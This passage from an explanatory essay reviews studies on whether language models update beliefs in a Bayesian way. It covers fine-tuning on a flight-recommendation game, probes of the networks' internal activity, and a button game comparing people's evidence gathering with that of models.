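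These results are impressive, but ProteinWorld is a larger version of John's blood test. The prompt supplies every hypothesis, the prior and everything needed to work out the likelihoods, so the game tests only the calculation. Twenty Questions is closer to open-ended thinking, because the model has to generate the animals itself. The researchers had to let it add new animals after every question, which strict conditionalization doesn't allow.

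### Training a model on a Bayesian's guesses

Researchers can also train a model to update in a Bayesian way. Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this with a game about flights. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used the same game to examine the resulting models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's preferences about these features stay the same, and the assistant has to infer them.

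Qiu and colleagues gave two copies of the model Gemma 2 9B extra training, called *fine-tuning*. One copy learned from the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and the other from the flights users preferred. Tsvilodub and colleagues report that the first copy agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model's rate of agreement was close to the one third expected by chance.

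This measure favours the first copy, which had learned from the assistant it was compared with. Still, a Bayesian's guesses, some of them wrong, could plausibly teach more than correct answers. After one round, nobody can know whether a user cares more about price or about stops, so getting the next answer right is partly luck. The Bayesian's recommendation reflects what the evidence so far supports. The first copy's mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the third choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy.

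The skill carried over to games in which the researchers reordered the evidence or replaced one of the user's choices with a random one. Tsvilodub and colleagues left other kinds of task to future work, so their results don't show whether a model trained on flights would also be better at updating its beliefs about patients or proteins.

### Three ways to interpret the results

One interpretation is that language models are capable despite being poor Bayesians. Their contradictions between separate chats support this, as do their failures when they answer without reasoning. A model's beliefs seem to be divided by conversation, like David Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, yet it is still useful on a wide range of subjects. That is evidence against the view that general capability requires one coherent set of probabilities. It is weaker evidence against the ideal claim, because the models that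 updated badly in Filbry and colleagues' games also did worse. However, those games were designed to have a correct Bayesian solution, which many of the tasks people give language models lack.

Another interpretation is that the models are approximately Bayesian internally, in a way their stated probabilities don't reveal. Researchers test this by examining the network's internal activity. Chlon and colleagues could read the running count of each symbol almost perfectly from this activity in a Qwen and a Llama model. When they copied the relevant part of Qwen's activity from one prompt into another, its prediction for the second prompt moved more than 85% of the way to its prediction for the first. Qwen therefore keeps a tally and uses it, but a model that merely copied frequencies would need the same tally.

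Tsvilodub and colleagues found something closer to a belief in the network's middle layers, from which they could estimate what it had inferred about a user's preferences. When they inserted a different belief into the copy that had learned from the Bayesian assistant, its recommendations changed roughly as Bayesian reasoning would require. The other copy barely responded in this way, but its results show that a model's answers can understate what it has inferred. An exact calculation based on its internal beliefs agreed with the Bayesian assistant 78% of the time, compared with 69% for its own recommendations.

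However, the original model showed almost no sign of such beliefs before the extra training, so this is not evidence that ordinary language models are already Bayesian about flights. The trained copy also did not seem to update one step at a time. When the researchers restricted the network to passing a running belief from round to round, its agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 56%. Agreement fell less, to 68%, when the network could collect the evidence from all the rounds at once. An exact Bayesian would reach the same posterior either way, but only passing a belief from round to round resembles conditionalizing on each choice as it arrives.

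The third possibility is that models use Bayesian calculation as a tool when a task calls for it. This best explains the jump from 0.64 to 0.97 when Gemma wrote out its reasoning, and the improvement when Gemini could run code. Gemma's reasoning listed the hypotheses, calculated each likelihood and applied Bayes' theorem. This possibility also fits the tug-of-war system, in which a language model writes a small probabilistic program for each question. If it is right, Bayesian updating is one thing a general intelligence can do, and recognizing when to use it has to come from something else. But the models in ProteinWorld were explicitly asked for probabilities, so the results don't show how often a model would use Bayes' theorem without such a strong hint.

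These interpretations can all be partly true. A model could keep accurate counts of the evidence within a prompt, contradict itself across chats, and do an exact calculation when asked.

Studies of language models would not settle how human minds work. A capable language model can show that broad ability is possible without coherent beliefs, but a brain might achieve that ability differently. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they could reproduce the conclusions of human reasoning without the process that led to them.

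Language models can be as accurate as people on a task overall but worse at choosing what evidence to collect. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had people and models play a game with four buttons, one of which lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players pressed buttons to gather evidence and then named the one they thought was biased toward red. People were right about 61% of the time, the best models did about as well, and an optimal player would have been right 68% of the time. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from misjudging the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, enough for several to match or beat people at that part of the task. It reduced their losses from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0 points, and every model remained worse than people at choosing which buttons to press.
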